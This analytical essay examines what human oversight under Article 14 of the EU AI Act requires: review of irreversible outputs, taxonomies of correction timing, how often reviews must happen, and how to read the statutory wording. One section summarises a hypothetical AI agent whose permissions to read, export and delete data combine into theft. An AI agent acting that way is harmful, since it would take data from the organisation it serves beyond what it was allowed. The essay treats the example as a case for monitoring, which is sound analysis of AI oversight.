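Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, focuses on the question of time in his analysis for In Principle. He starts with an ambiguity in (d), which could require both the power not to use the system and the power to disregard, override or reverse its output, or only one of them. If both were required, the Act would in effect ban high-risk systems whose outputs are irreversible. Wojdyło thinks many high-risk systems can produce such outputs, including some that run critical infrastructure, classify alarms or serve as medical devices.

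He therefore reads (d) in light of its purpose, which is to avoid undesirable effects. People can correct a mistake afterwards if the output is reversible. Otherwise, their only option is to decide, before the output takes effect, not to use the system in that situation.

A person can make that decision only if she knows about the situation in time. Someone who checks a sample may miss the harmful output, someone who watches outputs as they take effect sees it too late, and someone who follows only the overall figures can't identify it at all. Wojdyło concludes that where outputs are irreversible, a person must be able to assess each one before it takes effect.

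His example is a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam for prohibited behaviour and could automatically remove a student when it detects any. The removal is irreversible in the sense that the student loses the chance to take the exam. In Wojdyło's view, to comply with (d), an overseer must know about every case in which the system is about to remove someone. She must also have enough time to examine the case and either confirm the removal or set the system aside.

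He considers this realistic, and it probably is if alarms are rare, since the overseer doesn't have to look at students the system doesn't flag. Suppose 3,000 students sit a three-hour exam and the system flags 1 per cent of them. A single overseer would then have 30 cases, or one every six minutes. If the system were more sensitive and flagged 10 per cent, she would have 36 seconds for each. So the detection threshold, which somebody set before the exam, largely determines whether she can do her job. The exam board could also remove the time pressure by making the system's output reversible, letting flagged students finish and deciding later whether their papers count.

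Wojdyło thinks it is permissible to review only selected results afterwards if the outputs are reversible, such as results that people challenge. He also recommends periodically testing results that nobody has challenged. A loan refusal seems reversible, because the bank can reopen the application and lend the money later. A loan officer would then not have to read all 1,900 refusals that result from a threshold of 0.20. If she read one in twenty, she would spend about 24 hours on 95 files, plus the time needed for any refusals that applicants challenged.

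However, this sample has only a one-in-twenty chance of including the woman with the mistyped income. Otherwise she has to challenge the refusal herself, which she will probably do only if she suspects a mistake. A correction may also come too late. If she needed the money for a deposit on a flat, and the landlord has since found another tenant, reversing the refusal won't get her the flat. Wojdyło's distinction works best when reversing an output also reverses its consequences, which isn't always possible in consumer credit.

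Wojdyło requires "ex ante" oversight for irreversible outputs, by which he means oversight after the system has produced an output but before the output leads to any action. A committee that fixed a threshold months earlier has not exercised this kind of oversight. Slides on the Council of Europe's website instead use "ex-ante" for oversight before deployment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses "real-time oversight" for oversight at the moment Wojdyło has in mind. A passage from the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), quoted in Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, describes that moment as the critical window in which a person can still intervene before an output takes effect.

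Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, goes further than Wojdyło. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025) usually recommends that a person validate each action beforehand in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It does not particularly recommend intervening only afterwards, because effects on fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In one example, a system proposes how much public aid a family should receive. An official must validate each amount against the family's economic and social information, because the decision has a large impact and need not be immediate.

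A consumer loan is similar in both respects, so by AESIA's standard the loan officer should probably read every refusal. This would take 475 hours for every 10,000 applications, which is expensive but possible. However, the guide also concedes that in many cases there are too many actions for people to intervene in each one. The alternative it describes is the later intervention that it discourages.

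### What the bank owes an applicant

Besides the argument about preventing harm, there is a moral argument that an applicant is entitled to a judgment on the merits of her own case, which even a well-chosen threshold cannot provide. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice. It requires a decision-maker to assess each case without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them, and Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly argues that predictive algorithms in courts are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice, because their authority comes from insights about populations.

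An earlier paper by Binns, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why better software would not solve the problem. A trained model gives the same result to everyone with the same features, based on what happened to earlier people who shared them. Adding features makes the groups smaller, but the result still depends on group membership. Binns connects the opposing idea of justice in the particular case, which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, with Aristotle's remark that it is impossible to make correct general statements about some things, including human behaviour. A person in the loop may be able to serve this aim by considering information that the algorithm does not, and by weighing mitigating circumstances in ways it could not.

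Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.40. Her income was irregular for two years while she cared for her father, and she has just signed a permanent employment contract, which the system has no field for. If the scores are calibrated, 60 of every 100 applicants with her score would repay, and she is one of the 60. The bank refuses her at a threshold of 0.20, and would also refuse her at 0.33, the threshold that took account of the harm to people wrongly refused. If the committee raised the threshold to include her, it would also approve the 40 applicants with her score who would default.

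The score is sound and the committee has weighed the right costs, yet the bank turns away someone who would have repaid, without anyone considering the fact that distinguishes her. A loan officer could read the contract and approve the loan. The contract is a factor beyond the algorithm's inputs, and the Dutch data protection authority wants human assessors to consider such factors under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

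Individual justice is a different demand from accuracy, although the example makes it look like a way to get more accurate decisions. Suppose the provider adds a field for employment contracts, and the applicant's score falls to 0.15. She now gets her loan, but only because earlier borrowers with similar entries repaid theirs. On the strict definition she still hasn't received individual justice, though few applicants would complain about being approved on that basis.

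It is also doubtful that people often provide it. A loan officer who trusts permanent contracts is presumably relying on her experience of other borrowers. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees (short sequences of questions about a few facts) can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If judges with a defendant in front of them mostly follow a few cues, a loan officer with fifteen minutes per file may do the same. But a tree can predict most decisions correctly even if the judge departs from it in the few cases where something unusual matters. The paper gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as reasons for letting a person override an algorithm, and those are the two situations in which the bank's applicants need someone.

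Human attention may also be distributed unevenly. Binns identifies this as a challenge for systems with humans in the loop, along with reconciling individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination. If the bank owes every applicant a judgment on the merits, the review band is not enough, because the software still refuses 1,100 applicants automatically. Reviewing only the refusals that people challenge would probably give confident and well-informed applicants more of the loan officer's time.

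The moral argument therefore supports something close to Wojdyło's position on reversible outputs, provided that applicants can easily reach a person. In the 2019 paper, Binns gives the need for "occasional individualised consideration" as one reason for keeping a human in the loop, which is much less than having a person read every file. The argument's legal weight is also uncertain, because Article 14(2) does not mention a right to individual judgment. Individual justice helps explain why lawmakers might have wanted (d), but it is not enough by itself to establish that every refused applicant has a claim under it.

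### Recording each action of an agent

Some commentators want to apply Article 14 to each action an AI agent takes. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, argues that oversight has to work at the level of individual actions because that is where harm occurs. In its example, an agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Each operation would pass a reasonable check before deployment, but together they can amount to stealing the data and deleting the original.

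According to the post, the system should therefore decide whether to permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and should record the reason. Each risk estimate should include a measure of uncertainty. If the estimate is 0.4 and the plausible range is 0.35 to 0.45, the deployer knows roughly how risky the action is. If the range is 0.15 to 0.85, the deployer knows very little and might want to send more such actions to a person. The system should also keep a log that reveals tampering and update its risk estimates as conditions change.

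The post is one commentator's reading of the Act, and it also directs readers to an open-source tool that does this kind of work. More importantly, software makes most of the decisions that the post recommends recording. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in the comments, compares the arrangement to a bank that scores every transaction in real time and passes a small fraction to staff. The fraction is adjustable, so somebody chooses it in advance. The post describes a review band with better records, and it supports the strict view less than its emphasis on individual actions suggests.

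Another commenter, Remy Wehrung, objects that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. Sirkkavaara replies that nobody outside the company can check whether the permissions were justified without seeing what the agent did with them. Both points seem right. The records would let an overseer find an action and perhaps reverse it, as (d) requires, but if the data has already left the company, the overseer would have had to see the export beforehand.

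### Speed, volume and the mandatory click

Wojdyło doesn't think the Act imposes a general duty to have a person take part in every decision. He finds such a duty only in particular cases, such as remote biometric identification, under Article 14(5), and the assessment of a person's risk of committing a crime, where an exception to the prohibition in Article 5(1)(d) allows certain systems only in support of a human assessment. He accepts that the risks of other systems may also make human participation necessary. He reads ability (e) more loosely than (d), so that high-level command might satisfy it.

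His rule for irreversible outputs is hardest to apply to systems that act very fast. Suppose a high-risk system in an electricity network disconnects a line within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault. If an engineer had to approve each disconnection, the fault could spread before she read the alert. Prior review would then increase the risks that oversight is supposed to reduce.

Wojdyło acknowledges that reviewing each case beforehand may be very difficult in critical infrastructure. But he warns providers against using the words "as appropriate and proportionate" to drop an ability listed in Article 14(4). He thinks this wording allows lighter or less frequent oversight where risks are small, and some tailoring of oversight to the nature of the system. Beyond that, he argues, providers should normally change the system to fit the Act, even if this makes the system less efficient.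 In a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) similarly reserves lighter approaches for lower-risk uses and asks for more robust, fail-safe processes where the risk to people's rights is high.

This is reasonable for exams and loans, where a delay of a few minutes or days does relatively little harm. A network protection system that waits for approval loses the benefit of being automatic, and it is hard to see how it could comply with Wojdyło's rule. That is a reason to doubt that (d) requires prior review of every irreversible output, though not a reason for the bank to avoid such review.

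Another objection is that required participation may be worthless. The bank could make a loan officer press "confirm" before each refusal letter goes out, and she could press it 300 times a day without reading anything. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, say policymakers fall into a trap when they respond to an algorithm's shortcomings by adding a human to the process. Melanie Fink's chapter on Article 14, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), also cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. Fink analyses effective oversight in terms of the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. The loan officer might have the authority but lack the understanding and a suitable environment.

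Even when a person makes a real decision, it can be hard to show later that they did more than click a button. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another Futurium post, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asks whether the hospital could show six months later what she saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and what other information she had. A record containing only "approved" or "overridden" would include none of these details.

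The objection is decisive against a rule that only requires a person to click, but the best version of the strict view includes further requirements. The overseer in Wojdyło's exam example has time to examine the case, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers training, authority and support. To check whether reviewers are exercising judgment, AESIA also suggests that a provider can build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff catch them. The bank could prepare twenty files with monthly income in the annual field, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many the loan officer notices. AESIA would confine this to test environments, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one. The bank would therefore learn whether she can spot such mistakes, but not whether she still looks for them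 after a long day of real applications.

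## The view that advance settings count only with supervision in operation

Suppose nobody at the bank reads individual refusals, but an analyst studies refusal rates every month and can have the threshold changed or the system stopped. On an intermediate reading of Article 14, the committee's choice of a 0.20 threshold can then be part of human oversight, because somebody supervises the system that applies it. If the analyst left and the bank didn't replace her, the threshold would no longer count, even though the software would treat applicants as before.

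The most careful basis for this view is a taxonomy in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which predates the longer paper on anticipatory oversight. Baum and Laux use the AI Act as background and do not claim to interpret its terms, so a court could accept their distinctions without drawing the same legal conclusions.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux ask what would happen without the person. They think it is unhelpful to ask whether she is "in" or "on" a loop. They call her role constitutive, and compare her to a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. Her role is corrective if the system produces outputs by default but she can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself, and here they compare her to a switch.

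The loan officer's role is constitutive if the bank's refusal letters go out only after she confirms them, even if she confirms every letter without reading it. Her role is corrective if the letters go out at five o'clock unless she stops them. An older scale of automation puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels, but Baum and Laux consider them different in kind.

They classify human oversight as corrective. The officer who must confirm each letter is therefore part of the process and does not become an overseer just by confirming. She may also be an overseer if she can notice when the process goes wrong and act on it, but that is a separate role. The classification doesn't require an overseer to intervene often. Someone who watches attentively and leaves a sound output alone is still useful, because she would have stopped a defective one.

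Deployment approval is harder to classify. The system could produce no scores until the committee approved it in March, so the approval looks like a gate that the whole system passes through once. Baum and Laux limit their taxonomy to a system's operation, so they would presumably leave the initial approval out. After launch, the classification depends on how the bank words the approval. If it lapses after six months unless the committee renews it, the committee is a gate for everything after September. If it lasts until the committee withdraws it, the committee is a switch. An expiry date offers some protection against neglect, because the system stops if the committee forgets to meet, whereas under an open-ended approval it would keep running.

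### Three timings of correction

Within the corrective role, Baum and Laux distinguish three timings:

- In synchronous correction, a person monitors operations as they happen and can intervene before an output takes effect.
- In asynchronous correction, she reviews logs or results periodically and changes how the system will behave in future.
- In anticipatory correction, she sets constraints, boundaries or parameters before the system operates.

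Correction is synchronous if it comes before a decision takes effect and asynchronous if it comes after, however long the delay. If the bank holds its refusal letters until Friday and a loan officer checks the batch before they go out, she can still correct them synchronously. If the letters go out immediately and she reads them on Friday, her review is asynchronous, and on this account it helps only later applicants. The account has no obvious category for a loan officer who finds a mistaken refusal on Friday and reverses it. In lending, that may be the most useful thing she can do, and Article 14(4)(d) expressly mentions reversing an output.

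Baum and Laux illustrate anticipatory correction with a self-driving car. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so her role there is constitutive. It chooses its own route around traffic, but she can override the choice, so her role is corrective and synchronous. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct it. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if it starts braking 20 metres from an obstacle, she has less than a second and a half to notice a mistake and correct it. But someone may be able to adjust the system's trigger distance or sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law, and Baum and Laux count this as anticipatory correction.

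Setting the trigger distance involves a trade-off much like setting the loan threshold. A longer distance causes more needless stops, and a shorter one leaves less room to avoid a collision. Whoever sets the distance affects every later emergency but cannot intervene in any of them. That person must judge whether the limits on the system are adequate, while someone reviewing a braking incident judges whether the car responded acceptably in that case.

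### When a setting is more than a design choice

Engineers restrict a car's future behaviour whenever they design a part of it, and calling all of that oversight would be odd. Baum and Laux therefore name three features that together separate anticipatory correction from ordinary design. The correction targets a live decision process, it is made for a specific deployment, and people can revise it after inspecting how the system behaves. They consider the last feature the most crucial, since a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design.

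The bank's threshold of 0.20 could come about in three ways:

| Who sets the threshold | Targets a live process | Made for this deployment | Open to revision after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor fixes it for good before selling the system | No | No | No |
| The bank sets it once and never returns to it | Depends on who built the system | Yes | In principle |
| The bank reviews it every month | Yes | Yes | Yes |

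The vendor's permanent threshold is clearly a design choice, because nobody uses it to correct anything. It may still be sensible and protect applicants better than one the bank would have chosen.

The threshold that the bank sets once is a borderline case. Baum and Laux judge whether a process is live by the provider's runtime, which lasts from the system's initial deployment until its decommissioning. If the bank buys a product that other lenders already use, this period has begun by the time the committee meets. If the bank built the system itself, the period has not begun, and the same decision by the same committee is design. It is hard to see why this should matter to an applicant. (Whether the system is "in use" under Article 14(1) when the committee meets is a separate question.)

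It is also unclear whether the bank must revise the threshold or only be able to. Baum and Laux write that the person "can inspect operational behavior and revise" the constraints, which suggests being able to revise them is enough. But they also describe anticipatory correction as subject to iterative refinement, and a threshold that nobody has reviewed for three years has not been refined. If the ability is enough, almost any adjustable setting qualifies, even one that everyone has forgotten.

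### The person who sets a parameter and leaves

For Baum and Laux, even a setting with all three features is not necessarily human oversight, because that depends on their definition of a human overseer. The overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system in operation and intervene when needed, and must be able to do both in practice. Her role must also serve to reduce the AI system's risks substantially.

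A committee member who voted for 0.20 in January and hasn't opened a report since does not meet this definition. She may understand credit risk very well and have the authority to stop the system, but she would not find out that she needed to stop it. Being able to ask for the figures does little to change this, because systematic preparation presumably means that someone has given her the task, the information and the time to do it.

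Baum and Laux describe anticipatory correction as a mode in which the person does not monitor the system while it handles cases, yet they require an overseer to be in a position to monitor operations. Taken literally, these statements mean that nobody could become an overseer through anticipatory correction alone. But they suggest that anticipatory oversight may remain viable for AI agents whose actions are too fast, opaque or numerous for people to oversee reactively.

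The natural way to reconcile these statements is to treat inspection between rounds as a kind of monitoring. An analyst who studies April's refusals in May is then an overseer, and any new threshold she recommends is part of her oversight. But she qualifies as an overseer because she reviews what the system did, which is asynchronous correction. The choice of threshold counts as oversight only because it is part of a cycle that includes this review.

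Baum and colleagues argue similarly in their later paper, which makes inspection one phase of anticipatory oversight. They treat skipped or careless inspection as a separate failure, for which the principal can be blamed even if her original normative agenda was good. On this account, the committee that never returns to inspect has not finished its oversight, even if it chose the threshold well.

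Even a regular review may be poor. Baum and Laux warn that people who work with a system for a long time can come to see cases as the system presents them. Their example is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. She gradually adopts its assessment of which patients are in danger, and still relies on that assessment when she overrides an alert. Similarly, after three years of high scores for people who have recently moved to the country, the bank's analyst may regard them as bad risks and see nothing strange in their refusal rate. The committee has a further reason to find the threshold sound, because it chose the threshold itself. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation when one person both takes part in a process and oversees it, and the same remedy would suit the committee.

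### Correcting the system for the future

Wojdyło, writing for In Principle, reaches a similar position from the text of the Act. He assumes that high-level command of a system (human-in-command) does not include supervising individual cases. For example, if an AI system decides on employees' pay rises, the person in command checks that the results as a whole stay within a defined level of parity but does not examine any individual rise.

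Wojdyło asks whether this could satisfy Article 14(4)(e), the ability to intervene in a system's operation or stop it. He thinks it might if the aim of (e) is to let people correct faulty operation for the future rather than prevent a particular result. The overseer would then need to know the system's general method, its parameters and the trends in its results, all of which the bank's analyst could learn from monthly reports. He is tentative about this and considers ongoing monitoring the safest way to comply.

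His caution seems right, because (e) also mentions a stop button and a halt in a safe state, which suggest that somebody can act quickly. If the software started refusing every applicant, a committee due to meet in three weeks would be of little use. The bank would need someone on duty who could stop the system that day, even if the committee made all the other decisions.

Wojdyło does not extend the argument to (d) where outputs are irreversible. He thinks high-level command should always be present and that ongoing monitoring should normally supplement it. A committee that regularly reviews its threshold would therefore be doing something necessary, but the bank would usually need ongoing monitoring too.

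### Changing the scope of use as an intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) sets out a framework that allows for several kinds of supervision. It came out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Baum and Laux are among its many co-authors, so it is not independent support for their taxonomy.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a repeating process in which people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene. They argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns across many cases and change the system or how the organisation uses it. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts. The same person can work in more than one layer.

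One of their examples is an AI system that helps radiologists find bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who disagrees with the system about one patient can override it. Senior radiologists and safety staff study alert rates and clusters of disagreement over weeks or months. If they find a problem, they can have the model retrained, suspend its use or change its "deployment scope or use conditions". In a shorter version of the example, a governance committee limits the system to certain groups of patients.

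The framework treats at least one of the four advance settings, scope of use, as a possible act of oversight, but there the staff change the scope in response to something they found by monitoring. Suppose the bank restricts its loan system to existing customers. If it did so in January because its lawyers advised caution, the restriction would be an initial condition of use. If it did so in June because the analyst had found that the scores were unreliable for new customers, it would be a systemic intervention. New customers get a loan officer in both cases, but in June the bank has somebody who can find out whether the restriction was needed and whether it is enough.

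Gaube and colleagues also show why case-level review is still needed when someone supervises overall patterns. In their hiring example, a system scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio can cause transcription errors that lower the score, and the errors get worse if English is not the applicant's first language. A hiring manager who sees a high error rate for one applicant can ignore the score and assess her independently. A technician who compares scores across groups can discover that the problem is widespread and stop the scoring. But this comes too late for an applicant the company has already rejected, and the manager might never notice the pattern.

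Adding overseers can also lead each to rely on another. When Gaube and colleagues documented the hiring example, they found that responsibility might become diffuse between two formally designated overseers. Similarly, the bank's analyst could assume that a loan officer catches data-entry errors, while the loan officer assumes that the analyst has caught them. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk on paper, using their framework. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether organisations that follow it cause less harm.

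### How often somebody must look

An obvious objection to the intermediate view is that it requires supervision without saying how much is enough. The bank could appoint an analyst, schedule one review a year and claim to meet the condition. In their examples, Gaube and colleagues suggest weekly or monthly reviews of trends for air traffic control and CT scans, and quarterly clinical reviews for insulin delivery, with additional reviews after incidents. These intervals are illustrations by people who know the fields, and nobody has tested them against other intervals.

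People who hold the view can answer that Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, so no single interval would suit every system. Wojdyło accepts less frequent oversight where risks are small, but thinks a highly autonomous system with serious effects could need constant attention. Baum and colleagues would likewise judge a principal by whether her inspection and revision were commensurate with the risks of the deployment.

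Estimating how much harm builds up between reviews makes this standard more concrete. Suppose a change in the bank's incoming data causes ten extra wrongful refusals a day. If the fault is equally likely to begin on any day, an average of half the review interval passes before the next review. With weekly reviews, about 35 extra people are wrongly refused before anyone can find the fault, compared with about 150 with monthly reviews, 450 with quarterly reviews and 1,800 with yearly reviews. A bank that chose yearly reviews would have to explain why that number was acceptable.

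But more frequent reviews are not always more informative. Suppose 200 recent arrivals to the country apply each month, the bank normally refuses 20 per cent of them, and a fault raises this to 30 per cent. In a month, the analyst would see about 60 refusals where she expected 40. Chance alone would produce 60 or more in fewer than one month in a thousand. In a week, she would see about 15 where she expected 10, but chance alone would produce 15 or more in roughly one week in sixteen. If she reacted every time, she would often be responding to random variation. Repayment figures would take even longer to show a problem, since a borrower may take a year to default.

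The bank therefore needs to review the system at several intervals. It might check daily that the system is working, monthly that refusal rates are stable, and yearly that scores still match repayments. Baum and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for agents, in which short reviews supply material for longer ones. Automatic alerts can prompt a review between scheduled dates, but only for kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for.

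Regular reviews also achieve little if nothing happens as a result. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months overseeing an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors had to read logs of its conversations and give feedback on at least five a week, which is asynchronous oversight in Baum and Laux's sense. They remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface. They had some reason to be unsure, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and it was used to update the assistant only once.

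Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for a missing connection between what overseers do and how the system behaves. Their study is small, concerns a task with fairly low stakes, and examines the tutors' experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. But the bank could easily create the same situation. If the analyst sends twelve reports a year to a committee that never acts on them, she checks the system often enough but has no influence on it.

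A defensible version of the intermediate view would therefore require reviews that are frequent enough to limit the harm and can change the settings. Even with monthly reviews, about 150 people would be wrongly refused before the analyst found the fault in the data. Fixing the fault would protect the next month's applicants, but those 150 would still have no loan unless somebody reopened their files. Supporters of the intermediate view can also require the bank to reopen them, but they would then be relying on the power over individual outputs that the stricter reading demands.

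## What the wording of Article 14 supports

Whether somebody at the bank must be able to reopen those 150 files depends on a few phrases in Article 14. Lawmakers changed several of them between the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the Act they adopted in 2024. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, compare the proposal with the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and with the provisional agreement that followed. Three of the changes matter here:

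| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overseers must understand | The system's capacities and limitations, fully | The same, sufficiently | The relevant capacities and limitations, properly |
| Allowance for proportionality | Abilities "as appropriate to the circumstances" | Oversight proportionate to the system's risks, stated in the first paragraph | Measures commensurate with risks, autonomy and context; abilities "as appropriate and proportionate" |
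| Stopping the system | A stop button or similar procedure | A halt in a safe state, except where interference would increase risks or impair performance | A halt in a safe state, with no exception |

The Council's contribution to these changes is harder to isolate. Its French and Czech presidencies each proposed two sets of amendments to the oversight rules in 2022, and a Council of the EU (2022) document contains a compromise text prepared for the ministers' meeting of 6 December. According to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament included most of the presidencies' amendments in its own version.

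### "During the period in which they are in use"

This phrase in Article 14(1) could cover only the times when a system is processing cases, or the whole period from its first use until its withdrawal. Suppose the bank's committee changes the threshold on a Sunday in June, when no applications are coming in. The committee would be acting between two periods of use on the narrow interpretation, but on the broad one it would be acting within a single period that began when the system was first used in March.

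The broad interpretation fits the text better. Article 14 uses "operation" for the running of the system in abilities (a) and (e), and lawmakers could have used that word in the first paragraph too if that was all they meant. Other language versions, which are equally authentic in EU law, also support the broad interpretation. The German text refers to the *Dauer* (duration) of the system's use, and the French to its *période d'utilisation* (period of use). Neither suggests that the period ends each time the software is idle.

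Commentators disagree about when oversight takes place. The European Commission's summary of the article refers to oversight of systems "during their operation", but the summary has no legal force. Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica associate the article's human-machine interface tools with real-time control. A stop button fits that description, but a monthly chart of refusal rates is arguably an interface tool too. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes oversight of systems "throughout their lifecycle". That would normally include development, which seems too broad. Griesel and Matschak contrast the article's period of use with the Act's record-keeping rules, which they read as covering the entire lifecycle.

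The drafting history also gives some support to periodic reviews. In the 2021 proposal, ability (a) required that overseers could detect and address anomalies "as soon as possible". The adopted version omits those words, which makes a monthly review easier to defend, although ability (e) still implies that somebody can act quickly in an emergency.

The phrase best supports the intermediate view. The committee's revision of a threshold in June falls within the period of use, but its original choice in January came before the launch. People must also be able to oversee the system throughout the period, so one revision in June does not provide oversight for the rest of the year. Griesel and Matschak similarly conclude that providers must consider oversight when they design a system, but that the Act did not adopt approaches confined to the design stage. The phrase does not support the stricter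 reading, because it does not mention individual outputs.

### "Are enabled"

Article 14(1) requires that people "can" oversee the system, and Article 14(4) that they "are enabled" to do five things. The provider satisfies point (d), for instance, if a loan officer can reverse a refusal from her screen, whether or not she ever does. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* reports that Melanie Fink, in her chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary, similarly describes the provider's task as building the conditions for effective oversight into the system.

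This wording does not require a person to review every output. The 2020 White Paper had listed human validation before an output takes effect as one form of oversight, but Griesel and Matschak find no such general requirement in the legislative proposals. They leave open whether particular systems need real-time oversight. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article about AI in the courts, likewise treats judges who review each output as one group that a court might choose for the oversight role, so a court could presumably choose someone else.

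However, Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and an ability that exists on paper may be of little use in practice. Suppose the bank gives the loan officer ten hours a month to reconsider refusals. At 15 minutes each, she can reopen 40. She has the ability that (d) describes if 30 applicants complain, but if 100 do, she has no time for 60 of them, and the button on her screen for reversing refusals does little for those applicants. The bank would then have to give her more hours or find her help.

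Fink makes a related point about public authorities in a podcast summarised by Leiden University. Civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions that they lack the time or understanding to influence, which she describes as setting them up for failure. She also argues that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can give those affected the hearing they are entitled to. If Fink is right, the loan officer is more useful listening to applicants who object than confirming 1,900 refusals.

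The wording is therefore strong evidence against a general duty to review each case, but it still requires that someone be able to override the system. The risk committee's choice of threshold does not enable anyone to reverse a refusal, so the bank still needs a person who can.

### "As appropriate and proportionate"

If proportionality could remove an ability altogether, a provider might supply a scoring engine whose individual results nobody could reverse, and argue that point (d) was not appropriate for a product that handles thousands of cases. Wojdyło warns against this, but the text doesn't clearly settle the matter.

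"As appropriate" can easily mean "where appropriate". The five abilities are also not equally relevant to every system. Awareness of automation bias, for example, matters "in particular" for systems that give information or recommendations to a person who then decides. In the provisional agreement, the phrase was "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances", but the words "to the circumstances" were later removed. This was probably an editorial change, since an ability has to be proportionate to something, and Article 14(3) already names the risks, autonomy and context.

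The stop button's drafting history can be read in two ways. Parliament wanted an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risks or impair the system's performance, judged by the state of the art, but the final text leaves it out. Lawmakers may have refused to let providers drop ability (e) even when stopping the system is dangerous, or they may have thought that the general words on proportionality made a special exception unnecessary. Griesel and Matschak find the omission hard to understand. Their example is an AI system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, where switching it off could be fatal.

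The words "safe state" partly solve that problem. The hospital's system could hand over to a conventional alarm and alert the anaesthetist before it shuts down. She could then still stop the AI in a way that suits an operating theatre. This suggests that proportionality should first affect how an ability works, how fast someone can use it and how often they do so. It should remove the ability only if no version of it could reduce the risks to people that Article 14(2) covers. That might be true of overriding an emergency brake in the last second before a collision, but not of reversing a loan refusal, which takes a loan officer a few minutes.

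Article 14 also allows less leniency than the word "proportionate" suggests. It applies only to high-risk systems, so Griesel and Matschak expect the demands on oversight to be generally high, and they think those demands should rise with a system's degree of automation. A draft international standard they discuss distinguishes systems that perform a task while somebody stands ready to step in from systems that complete the whole task without outside intervention. If the bank stops using its scores as advice to loan officers and lets the software send refusals, the system moves from something like the first kind towards the second. On Griesel and Matschak's reading, the bank then needs more oversight and could hardly cite the system's new speed as a reason for less.

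The bank also cannot easily compensate for weak oversight by testing the system more thoroughly before approving it. In 2019, the High-Level Expert Group accepted less human oversight in principle, provided that testing was more extensive. But Griesel and Matschak read the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as cumulative, because Article 14(2) refers to risks that persist after the provider has applied the other requirements. They are unsure whether a provider that exceeds those requirements may do somewhat less on oversight, but think any reduction should be limited.

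Proportionality moderately favours the stricter reading for systems like the bank's, where overriding an output is easy and useful. It favours advance limits only for a small group of systems that are too fast for a person to act on an output in time.

Technical standards may settle much of this before a court does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could justify almost anything in hindsight as the best option. EN 18229-1 is the European standard meant to turn Article 14 into engineering and governance measures, and VDE still described it as forthcoming as of February 2026. Once a harmonised standard is in place, a provider that follows it can be legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

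### Measures that providers choose before selling a system

In the binding text, the best argument for advance limits comes from Article 14(3), which allows a provider to rely on built-in measures alone. If the provider builds in a hard cap on loan size and treats it as the oversight measure, it might seem that the bank could have human oversight without a person overseeing the system.

This argument confuses designing a measure with exercising oversight. If an engineer builds a stop button in 2027 and an analyst presses it in 2029, the analyst is overseeing the system. Article 14(4) connects the two by requiring that the people to whom the deployer has assigned oversight have the five abilities "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs. The 2021 proposal made the connection more directly by requiring that the measures themselves "enable" those people. Griesel and Matschak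 treat the abilities as minimum requirements for both built-in measures and those left to deployers. A cap that works without human involvement may be a useful safety feature, but it doesn't give anyone those abilities.

Under Article 14(3), an oversight measure that the deployer carries out must be one that the provider identified beforehand. If the software company's instructions for use include choosing a threshold with refused applicants in mind and comparing it with repayment figures every quarter, the bank's committee implements an oversight measure when it does this. The committee is only using a product feature if the instructions merely explain how to change the number. The bank can still do more than the provider asks, and a court would probably give it some credit for that.

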